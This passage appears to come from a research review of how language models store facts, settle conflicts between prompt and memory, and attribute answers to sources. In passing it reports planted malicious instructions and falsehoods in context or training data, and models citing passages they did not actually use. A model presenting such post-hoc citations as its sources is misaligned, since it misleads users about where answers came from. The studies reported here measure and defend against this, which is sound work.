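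MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx), with B = Σ v_i (Ak_i ⊙ Gk_i)ᵀ

Here k_i is the key of fact i and v_i its value, A and G are random matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. If the input is k_i, the term for fact i contributes v_i strongly, while the other facts add a little interference. The correct answer then leads every wrong one by a margin of at least

1 − C √(F log F / (md))

for F facts, m neurons and vectors of length d, where C is a constant and the keys and values point evenly in all directions. The number of weights is proportional to md, so the number of facts an MLP can hold grows almost in proportion to its size. No design can grow faster, because choosing one of F answers takes log₂ F bits.

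A margin just above zero is enough for recall when the MLP receives the exact key. Inside a transformer, attention supplies a slightly noisy key, so reliable recall needs a larger margin. For the same number of facts, the best version of the design needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than an earlier formula. The design explains how capacity can grow with size, but not why trained models reach 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter.

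### Eight billion parameters against 15 trillion tokens

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold 16 billion bits of information, or 2 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits, it would hold 3.6 gigabytes. Both figures are extrapolated from smaller models. The weights themselves take up 16 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. Allen-Zhu and Li could compress each parameter of their models to 8 bits without losing facts, but when they compressed it to 4 bits, the capacity fell from 2 bits of information per parameter to 0.7.

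A training corpus is far larger. At Meta's reported average for English of 3.94 characters per token, 15 trillion tokens come to about 59 terabytes of text, at least 16,000 times what the model can hold. If general knowledge of language compressed the text to 2.5 bits per token, the corpus would still contain 37.5 trillion bits. If the model used all its capacity to store text word for word, it could keep 0.04% to 0.08% of the corpus.

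Repeated text is a better use of that space. Under the same assumption, a software license of 1,000 tokens takes 2,500 bits, the capacity of roughly 700 to 1,250 parameters. If the license appears 1,000 times in the corpus, storing it once helps the model predict every copy better, and each copy gives training another chance to store it. A distinctive string, such as a serial number, takes more bits per token, but the model can't predict it without storing it. Unusual surrounding text may also give the string a key that overlaps little with other keys.

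On average, the model has only 0.001 to 0.002 bits of capacity per training token. It may still be able to reproduce some passages in full while storing nothing specific about most others.

Facts take up much less space than the text that states them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They assumed, without measuring, that the 20.5 billion words in those sources contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about 0.7 bits per word.

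### Guessing a model's size from what it knows

Most leading companies don't disclose how many parameters their models have. If capacity grows with size, a test of obscure facts might reveal how large a model is. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) used AI to help write 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty. They included questions about when little-known institutions were founded and what fields computer scientists work in. Among 93 open models of known size, accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Li used this trend to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores.

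The estimates have been unstable. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reanalyzed the first version and found two main problems. The code raised negative scores to zero at each difficulty level, which helped small models most and made the line too flat, although the paper denied doing this. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably size closed models, and later published a version with fewer ambiguous questions and no penalty for wrong answers. These are the resulting estimates for GPT-5.5:

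| Analysis | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | 9.7 trillion | 3.2–29.0 trillion |
| Sturgeon and Chan's correction | 1.5 trillion | 0.3–8.3 trillion |
| Li, revised version | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |

The limit on bits per parameter barely narrows these ranges, because all 1,400 answers would fit into 14,000 parameters even at 20 bits per fact. The estimates depend on closed models learning obscure facts roughly as efficiently as open models of the same size, which may not be true if a company trains on more text about obscure subjects.

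Small differences in accuracy also produce large differences in estimated size. A model that loses 10 points because it refuses to guess appears about four times smaller. Li's estimates for Claude Opus fell from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. Letting DeepSeek V4 Pro reason before answering raised its score by 17.3 points, enough to multiply its estimated size by 12, though its weights were the same. Above 1 trillion parameters, the line is based on only two open models.

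The comparison among open models is more reliable. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number in use. Sturgeon and Chan warn that this difference is partly due to how little the number in use varied between models. But Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiments support the same conclusion. An ordinary model had only 1.3 times the capacity of a 32-expert model with the same total size, even though the 32-expert model used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time.

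Li also found that open models of a given size hardly improved on obscure facts between September 2023 and June 2026. Sturgeon and Chan had found the same in the first version's data, whichever way they scored the answers. Over a similar period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test that relies heavily on reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month at a given size. Better training can teach a small model to answer more questions by reasoning, but the model can't work out obscure facts, such as the year a little-known museum opened, that way.

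## Which source prevails when context and weights disagree?

If a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital, a model that learned "Warsaw" in training has two possible answers, and the answer it gives shows which source it used. Its answer depends on how the false statement reads, how well the model knows the fact and how the question is worded. Commercial models from early 2026 nearly always repeated a false statement when nothing in the prompt cast doubt on it.

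### Replacing the answer in a passage

This kind of experiment goes back to Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions that a model could answer from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another name. In one passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany. They then calculated the memorization ratio

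M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is how often the model still gives the original answer and p_s how often it gives the substitute. A model that answers "Germany" 20 times, "Taiwan" 60 times and something else 20 times has a ratio of 25%.

They tested versions of T5, an older Google model, after fine-tuning it to answer questions. On questions from the fine-tuning data, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest version to at least 50% for the largest, which had 11 billion parameters. The ratio was even higher when the substitute was absurd: when a name or place replaced a date or number, the model gave the original answer to familiar questions at least 83% of the time.

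Replacing one name in a true sentence leaves clues to the original answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, gave ChatGPT a sentence saying that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument, and it still answered "Washington D.C." They then had ChatGPT write complete false passages, such as one describing the royal palace and government offices in Néma, capital of the Kingdom of France. When the context contained only two such passages, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. When one passage supported the memorized answer and one contradicted it, GPT-4's ratio was 65.4%. So coherent false passages usually prevailed when unopposed, but much less often when another passage supported the memorized answer.

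### Memory heads and in-context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that decide between Warsaw and London. For each attention head, they measured how much its output favored one answer over the other:

Δ = (u_Warsaw − u_London) · o

Here o is what the head adds to the residual stream, and each u is the row of the unembedding matrix for its city. Heads with a consistently positive Δ are memory heads, and those with a consistently negative Δ are in-context heads.

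To change the outcome, they multiplied a head's value vectors by a number α. Suppose a memory head gives Warsaw a lead of 3 logits over London, while the rest of the model favors London by 2. Warsaw then leads by 1 and gets 73% of the probability the two cities share. With α = −0.7, the head favors London by 2.1 instead, so London leads by 4.1 and gets 98%. (This ignores any effect on later layers.)

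Yu and colleagues used that value of α on one memory head in Pythia-1.4B and tested it on 62,992 pairs of countries and false capitals. The share of in-context answers rose from 26% to 86%, while the share of memorized answers fell from 43% to 4%. Increasing the share of memorized answers was harder. Amplifying the same head raised it only to about 50%, perhaps because MLP layers also have to supply the fact.

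On a dataset with other kinds of facts, such as which company developed a chip, the same change made both the memorized answer and the answer from the context less common, so the head didn't act as a general switch between the two sources. Its weights mostly favored geographical words, which suggests that it probably contributes place names and has no broader role in choosing a source.

### The same head can have opposite effects

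Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role can change even when the facts stay the same. They switched off heads in a small Gemma model, first with a single false sentence about a capital in the prompt and then with a coherent false passage. These are the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the in-context answer in the first case:

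| Layer and head | Change with one false sentence | Change with a coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The last two heads worked against the context in the first prompt and supported it in the second. A head's contribution depends on the residual stream it reads, and a longer passage changes that stream.

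Interventions can also offset each other. With a coherent false passage in the context, the memorized answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the one head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Changing an early head alters the input to later ones, so switching off a head may help on its own but not in combination with others.

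Li and colleagues' remedy, JuICE, uses only heads whose effect has the same direction in every type of conflict. It runs the model once to save those heads' outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of them. Because the copies come from an undisturbed run, changing one head doesn't alter what the others add. The method reversed most answers drawn from the context, even when the passages were coherent. Individual heads therefore influence which source prevails, but memory heads found with one kind of prompt don't reliably predict which heads will favor memory with another.

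### Three kinds of conflict

By 2026, some studies had concluded that models cling to their training and others that they accept almost anything in the prompt. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the studies were testing different situations, or regimes, each with its own deciding factor:

- If the model sees a single document, the quality of the document decides.
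- If the model has already given its own answer and then sees a document that contradicts it, the deciding factor is how well the model knows the fact.
- If the instructions specify which source to use, the instructions decide.

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about the directors, authors and genres of creative works. Each false document was one confident sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." A smaller test with 100 questions varied the instructions. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer:

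| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

The models' familiarity with a fact mattered most in the second situation, as the framework predicts. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one for 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 71% of those about famous ones. Gemini was an exception and switched almost every time. DeepSeek's 53% makes it look more resistant than it was, because about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer.

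The effect appeared only when the conversation included the earlier answer as the model's own turn. GPT-5.5 then accepted the false sentence 84% of the time, compared with 98% when the prompt only stated that the model had given that answer.

The evidence for the framework is uneven. Jeripity Venkata didn't vary the quality of the documents, so that prediction rests on earlier work, especially Xie and colleagues' comparison of swapped names with complete passages. Llama also resisted the lone sentence more often for famous subjects (28%) than for obscure ones (5%), although the framework predicts that familiarity matters little in that case. A few of the sentences were impossible, such as one naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the US senator Rand Paul.

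### Context that suppresses an answer without contradicting it

An irrelevant passage can keep a model from using a fact it has stored. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, started with facts that each model could recall correctly. They then put one to four irrelevant passages in the prompt and asked multiple-choice questions with "unknown" as an option. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" 55% of the time and GPT-4o 50%, despite instructions to use their own knowledge as well.

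Even useful context could make a model answer "unknown" more often. In one example, the context says that Z-man was born on Earth, and the question is what shape his home planet is. The model only has to add that Earth is spherical. On biology questions of this type, Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" 24% of the time with no context and 63% of the time with the helpful fact.

The models still had the stored facts. When Cheng and colleagues prompted the models to write out their stored knowledge before answering, "unknown" responses to the questions with irrelevant passages fell below 5% for every model. They suspect that fine-tuning causes these responses, because most of its examples call for either the supplied text or the model's own knowledge and few call for both.

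Cheng and colleagues found that models disregard their trained answer in over 60% of cases involving scientific knowledge, but the effect was much weaker for common sense. Jeripity Venkata cites the 60% figure too broadly, treating this suppression as a baseline for every conflict. OpenAI's o1, the only reasoning model Cheng and colleagues tested, chose "unknown" just 6% of the time when given irrelevant passages. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so they may be less prone to this problem, but one early reasoning model is weak evidence for that.

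### Which factors hold up across models?

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the Warsaw and London experiment on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and added five other kinds of fact. Two patterns held up fairly well:

- Larger models gave memorized answers more often. Part of the reason is that small models often had no answer to recall. The smaller Pythia models, for example, couldn't name the author of any book in the test even without a conflict.
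- A coherent passage supporting the false answer made that answer more common in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points.

Other patterns depended on the model. Yu and colleagues found that models kept their memorized answer more often for countries that appeared frequently in the training data. Fouilhé and colleagues found a clear frequency effect in 17 of the 31 models but none in the two largest Qwen3 models, which may have seen even rare countries often enough. Further training after pretraining lowered reliance on memory by 13 points on average in Qwen3 but raised it by 21 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral 3 models.

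Irrelevant text had equally mixed effects. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's share of in-context answers from 29% to 93%, but lowered the share by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in one Ministral model.

The wording of the question mattered more than any of this. Qwen3-14B preferred the memorized capital in 0% of cases when the prompt contained "Q: What is the capital of Poland?" and in 95% when it contained "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead. This is probably because the first version looks like a reading test, while "of course" usually introduces something everyone knows. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that a preference for memory or context isn't a stable property of a model.

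They gave every model plain text to continue, without the formatting that chatbots normally receive, so the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary conversations. But the large effect of wording agrees with Jeripity Venkata's results for explicit instructions. It also means the trend with size can't be extended to commercial models, which are probably much larger and still accepted the lone false sentence almost every time.

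### Conflicts that involve pictures

Models that process images may rely more on memorized facts when a question shows a picture of something than when it names it. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave seven such models a false written statement, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the tower by name or with a photograph. They used only cases in which the model could identify the picture and had memorized the fact. When asked where a building was, Gemma-3-12B gave the memorized country 2% of the time if the question named the building and 83% if it showed a picture. The gap was smaller for most other models and facts, and Gemma-3-27B had almost none.

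The enrichment step of factual recall, when early layers add what the weights contain about a subject, seems to explain this. If the question names the building, attention at the name picks up the false statement early, and the MLP layers then add less of the stored fact. If the question shows a picture of the building instead, the model needs more layers to recognize it, so the false statement has little influence on this step.

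Two interventions support this account. Blocking attention from the building's name to the false statement made memorized answers more common, and restoring the original MLP outputs canceled most of that increase. When Paraselli and colleagues moved activations for the picture from a late layer to the first, memorized answers became nearly as rare as they were for names. Under this account, it is unclear how a model that recognizes a building so late can still recall its location.

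They also put a photograph of the tower into the context, with the statement "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo". Memorized answers became more common when the question named the tower in words and less common when it showed the same photograph. A different photograph of the tower had a weaker effect. A false caption may therefore influence answers about one image much more than answers about the same object in general.

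### When the weights contain two answers

Training data also contradicts itself, so the weights can hold conflicting answers before a user types anything. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) trained four small models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of them had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as which university they attended.

The researchers applied the logit lens to GPT-2 XL and compared it with a copy trained without the contradictions. Both models' predictions became steadily more certain up to layer 40 of 48. After that, the copy's predictions grew more certain still, while those of the model trained on the contradictions became less certain as the second answer gained probability. The other three models showed the same pattern. The conflict may begin earlier, though, in a form the logit lens can't decode.

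Pham and colleagues then tried to switch the models from one stored answer to the other. Amplifying 30 heads with JuICE worked in 84% to 99% of cases for invented people, but in only 48% to 78% for real people and events. The real subjects probably also appeared in the original training data, in ways the researchers couldn't control.

The researchers found no set of heads that settles conflicts in general. Patching only the heads that mattered in at least half of the cases changed at most 52% of answers about invented people and 29% of those about real subjects. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve each answer and the stronger signal prevails. This would explain why the same model can give different answers to two versions of a question, but they didn't test the MLP layers, which supply much of the stored information.

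### A supplied document or a planted falsehood?

A user who uploads a new price list wants the model to follow it even if the weights contain different prices, but a user whose search tool returns a page with a planted lie wants the model to reject it. The text alone may not show whether it is correct. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of Argentina's footballers, who were world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. News of Spain's win contradicts the weights of a model trained before the final, just as a false report would.

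A model could still use other clues, such as where the text came from and whether the fact is likely to have changed. The director of a film doesn't change after its release, so the models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment had a reason to doubt the false sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accepted at least 98% of them anyway. GPT-5.5 knew only 62% of the answers and Claude 52%, so for many questions they had no correct answer of their own. But in the version that only reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, the model accepted the false sentence equally often whether that answer had been right or wrong.

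Both models rejected most of the false sentences when the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge. But whoever wrote the prompt had already decided which source to trust, so this shows that the models follow instructions well, not that they can detect falsehoods. The same instruction could make a model reject the true report about Spain. Without such help, plausible falsehoods can greatly reduce accuracy. Jeripity Venkata cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which such falsehoods lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% on tasks that called for its own knowledge.

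Training a model to always prefer one source would replace one kind of error with another. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on passages with substituted answers, which cut the memorization ratio on familiar questions from 29.5% to 2.6% and improved accuracy on unfamiliar ones. A model trained this way would also be more likely to repeat false information planted in its context. *Task Matters* (2025) warns of the opposite error, where a model grading other models' answers relies on its own knowledge and may mark an answer wrong even though it follows the supplied document correctly.

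A more selective approach is to train on both kinds of case. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to keep a correct stored answer when the retrieved passages are wrong. On questions the models could answer without passages, this improved accuracy with wrong passages by an average of 22.89% over ordinary reinforcement learning, while accuracy with correct passages stayed about the same. Stored answers that have become outdated since training are harder to handle, because the model may be just as certain of them as of answers that are still correct.

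## Can an output be traced to the passage or training document behind it?

When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the answer shows which source the model used, but most documents contain no such contradiction. If a user uploads a page about the Space Needle and asks which city it is in, "Seattle" could come from the page, from any of thousands of training documents, or from both.

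A passage supports an answer if a reader could use it to confirm the answer, and it causes the answer if the model would have answered differently without it. The uploaded page supports "Seattle" even if the model ignored the page. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls finding supporting passages corroborative attribution and finding causal ones contributive attribution. Whether a passage caused an answer can be tested by changing the prompt and running the model again, but the same test for a training document requires retraining the model.

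### Why attention weights are weak evidence

Checking which tokens the model attended to as it wrote "Seattle" would take less compute, but it is an unreliable way to find the source. A head can attend strongly to a token without affecting the answer, as in the earlier "Eiffel Tower" example. A passage that mattered can also receive little attention, because lower layers may already have copied its content to other tokens.

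*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Jain and Wallace, which found that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance and that changing the weights often had little effect on the output. When attention is used to attribute a transformer's output, the weights are usually averaged over all heads. In the *ContextCite* tests, this worked almost as well as removing passages for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini.

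Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry improved on averaging attention weights across heads by giving each head its own coefficient, which they learned by removing random tokens and measuring the effect. Learning the coefficients takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half as long as one run and is about as accurate as doing many removals for that answer. Attention weights therefore contain useful evidence, but it took removal experiments to find out which heads provide it.

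### Removing passages at random

ContextCite keeps the model's original answer and removes a random selection of passages or sentences from the prompt, each with a probability of one half. It then computes the probability p that the model would give the same answer. After at least 32 such runs, it fits a simple substitute for the model, called a surrogate:

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + ...

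Here v₁ is 1 if the first passage is in the prompt and 0 if not, and w₁ is that passage's score. The left side is the logit of p, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model answers "1932". Passage 1 gives the date, passage 2 mentions the bridge's 50th anniversary in 1982, and passage 3 describes the town hall. If the fit gives b = −3 and scores of 4, 2 and 0, the surrogate predicts:

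| Passages in the prompt | Logit | Probability of "1932" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 27% |
| 3 only | −3 | 5% |

Removing random combinations of passages helps when passages overlap. If either passage 1 or passage 2 were enough to give 95% on its own, removing one at a time would change nothing, so both would look irrelevant. Random removal sometimes takes out both, and an ordinary fit would then give each a score of about 3.

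The fitting method, LASSO, pushes small scores to zero, which suits the problem because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. On three datasets, ContextCite matched or outperformed attention, gradients and text similarity at predicting the effect of removing sentences. When the context contained a planted malicious instruction, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

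The method works less well for facts the model already knows. If the model also learned "1932" in training, the probability of that answer stays high with every passage removed, and all the scores are close to zero. Such scores show only that the model could have answered without the passages. It may still have read the date in passage 1 when that passage was in the prompt, although Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues interpret such scores as a sign that the answer came from training.

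### Do a model's citations name the passages it used?

Many systems that search for documents have the model cite them in its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it. If a model answers from memory and then looks for a matching passage to cite, the citation may be correct but is unfaithful.

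Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this with the substitution method described earlier. They changed a value, usually a date, wherever it appeared in the retrieved passages, and counted an answer as coming from memory if it repeated the original value. In one case, the altered passages said the Seljuk Empire was founded in 1866, but Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1037 and cited two of those passages.

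The share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% in the 14-billion-parameter model, and was 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of these answers, about the same rate as for answers from the passages. Abbas and colleagues then changed every copy of a value in the passages at once. In about 360 of its 408 cited claims (88%), Qwen2.5-7B gave the new value and cited a passage that contained it. Even those citations may not identify the passage that affected the answer, because all the copies changed together.

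The rates also depend on how believable the change is. Qwen2.5-7B kept its original answer 4.6% of the time when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years, so some of these cases are sensible rejections of an absurd date. The rate rose with size within the Qwen family, but the commercial models discussed earlier accepted almost every lone false sentence, so it is unclear what to expect from larger models.

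Without changing the passages, it is hard to detect when a model cites a passage for an answer that came from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested whether ContextCite's scores could distinguish answers from memory from those based on the passages, and the scores did no better than chance (AUROC 0.507). Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.79. But this mostly measures whether the model already knew the value, and a model can know a value and still take its answer from the passages. Of 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could make without any passages, 191 still followed the text when it was changed.

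Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim also scored close to chance, apparently because it failed to notice wrong numbers. Abbas and colleagues attribute the score to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. That would be a problem in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because none of the cited passages still contained the value the model gave from memory.

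Another test is to plant words from the model's answer in a different passage and see whether the model then cites that passage. Wallat and colleagues did this with Command R+, a model built to answer from documents. It cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random and 57% of the time when the passage was relevant but previously uncited. The 57% figure comes from one model and from passages altered to attract a citation, though it is sometimes reported as the share of all citations that are unfaithful.

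Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added controls without the planted words. Planting four words moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of claims on four datasets. In one case, the researchers copied part of a sentence about Heath Ledger playing the Joker into the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model then cited the summary, though the article on Ledger was still in the prompt. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did about as badly. The test shows that models choose citations partly by matching words, but they may still have used the right passage when answering.

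van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a possible reason in Llama-3.1-8B. They used activation patching to compare runs with a relevant and an irrelevant document, such as one that did or didn't mention Uganda's capital. Patching the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The activation at the answer itself mattered less. The model may therefore decide whether to cite by matching names, in parallel with working out the answer.

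### Influence functions

For a training document, the ideal test is to train the model again without it. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

influence = g_outᵀ H⁻¹ g_doc

Each g is a gradient, a list with one number per weight that indicates how the model's loss on a text would change if that weight increased slightly. One gradient is for the output and the other is for the training document. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. A positive score means that the output should become more likely if the document counts more in training, and less likely if the document is removed.

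Suppose a model has only two weights, and the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first and 1 along the second. If the output's gradient is (1, 1), document A's is (2, 0) and document B's is (0, 1), then taking the dot product of each document's gradient with the output's gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Dividing each weight's contribution by its curvature changes the scores to 0.5 and 1. B has more influence because training can move the second weight further before the loss on other documents rises enough to stop it.

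The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the change is tiny. It is also impossible to compute exactly for a large model. For 8 billion weights, H would have 64 quintillion entries, and each training document's gradient would have 8 billion. Researchers therefore approximate H layer by layer, compress the gradients, or both.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC to estimate influence in four models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. In larger models, the influential texts more often shared an abstract theme with the output than its wording. Influence fell to nearly zero when the key phrases came in the opposite order, which fits the reversal curse described earlier. They checked their estimates against a substitute for retraining that required less compute.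 They studied models before fine-tuning, so their results concern how a response became possible, not why a finished chatbot gave it.

### Tests against actual retraining

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compared several methods on GPT2-small, a model with 124 million parameters that is cheap enough to train repeatedly. They retrained it on random subsets of the data and measured how well each method predicted the ranking of the resulting changes, where 1 would be a perfect rank correlation:

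| Method | Rank correlation | Time for 487 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, with compressed gradients | 0.34 | 287 seconds |
| Gradients without curvature | 0.06 | 210 seconds |
| Similarity of activations | 0.01 | 0.15 seconds |

A smaller test removed single documents from a set of 1,024 and repeated the training with 50 random seeds. LoRIF's scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects of removal. Such scores may help to find groups of documents worth inspecting, but they are weak evidence about any one document.

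Repeatedly retraining OLMo-3-7B and the 70-billion-parameter Apertus was not feasible, so Li and colleagues trained each model for one more step on the top-ranked documents and measured how much more likely the output became. On OLMo, the documents LoRIF chose raised the output's probability by 0.99%, compared with 0.14% for documents chosen by similarity, although another model rated the two sets about equally relevant. This test measures the effect of a little extra training, which may differ from the effect of removing the documents. It covered only fine-tuning data, with up to 3.8 million examples, and not the far larger pretraining corpus.

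Retraining works best as a test when few documents contain a fact. In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers planted falsehoods in training data, such as the claim that the Italian cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. They then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject and retrained the model. It repeated the falsehoods less often than when simpler methods had chosen the examples. A fact like "The Space Needle is in Seattle" is much harder to trace. If thousands of documents support it, removing any one of them will hardly change the answer, and there may be no single document responsible for it.

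### Searching for exact copies

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace to compare a model's output with trillions of training tokens, without estimating what caused the output. According to Barez and colleagues, it starts at each word of the output and finds the longest stretch of text that also occurs in the training data, then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. A sorted index of the corpus, called a suffix array, makes the search fast.

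A match proves that the text was in the training data, which an influence score can't do, but not that the model learned the text from that document. In an output about Celine Dion, one of the matches was "performing at a young age and gained", a phrase the model could have picked up from many biographies or put together itself.

The search also misses documents that state the same fact in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with code, where renaming variables breaks a long match into short pieces that occur in many files. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower at ranking the true source than a method designed to handle such changes.

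### When the training data are secret

The methods differ greatly in the access they need:

| Method | Access needed | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a passage and asking again | Control of the prompt | One new answer |
| Removing random passages | Control of the prompt, token probabilities | 32 to 256 runs |
| Attention with learned coefficients | The model's internals | Less than one run, after about 64,000 to learn them |
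| Influence functions | Weights and training data | Seconds to hours, usually after computing a gradient for every document |
| Exact text search | Training data | A search of the index |
| Retraining | Training data and the whole training process | At least one training run |

Most leading companies disclose neither their weights nor their training data, so outsiders can use only the first method fully. They can still test whether an answer depended on a passage, for example by changing a date in the passage and checking whether the date in the answer reliably changes too. Some services don't provide the token probabilities that ContextCite needs. Running it on a smaller open model instead is risky, because *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that smaller stand-ins give less faithful attributions.

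An outsider can test whether the weights alone can produce an answer by asking the question without supplying any documents. If the model still gives a specific answer that it is unlikely to have guessed, its training was enough to produce it. This test doesn't identify the training document. A web search may find a page with the same text, but that doesn't show that the company trained on it. Trying to determine whether it did is called membership inference. If the model repeats an unusual error that appears on only one public page, that would be stronger evidence, though the model could have learned the error from a copy.

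Software can also rank suspected sources without access to the model's weights. *DataDignity* (2026) trained a scoring model to rank candidate documents as sources for a model's response. The researchers had trained the target models on those documents, so they knew the right one was in the collection. When the training corpus is secret, the source may not be among the candidates, and the highest-ranked document may just be the most similar one.

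## Can a prompt be reconstructed from a model's internal states?

The methods for tracing an answer all start from the text of documents, but sometimes only the model's activations remain. For example, a company might delete its users' prompts but keep the numbers its model computed from them. Anyone with the model's weights and its activations at every position can often recover a prompt word for word. Recovery from a single activation or from the model's reply is much less reliable.

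### Why different prompts give different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for almost all settings of the weights, different prompts give different activations at the last token. In symbols, for prompts s and s′ and weights θ:

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

where r is the final layer's activation at the last token. A function with this property is called injective. The result is surprising because parts of a transformer do discard information. Normalization gives almost the same result for a vector and its double, and an attention head that averages 0 and 4 gets the same output as one that averages 1 and 3.

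The proof has five steps:

1. Fix two different prompts and treat the weights as the variables. The squared distance between the two activations is then a function of the weights, and the prompts collide wherever it equals zero.
2. A transformer consists of additions, multiplications, exponentials and other smooth operations, so this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
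3. The function isn't zero everywhere, because someone could choose weights by hand that separate the two prompts. If the prompts first differ at the fifth token, one head can attend to that token and carry it to the last position.
4. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of producing a collision. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so this holds for all pairs at once.
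5. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into a set that has none. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

A model with a single weight w illustrates steps 2 and 4. If one prompt gives the activation 3w and another gives w² + 2, the two activations are equal only when w is 1 or 2. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being either.

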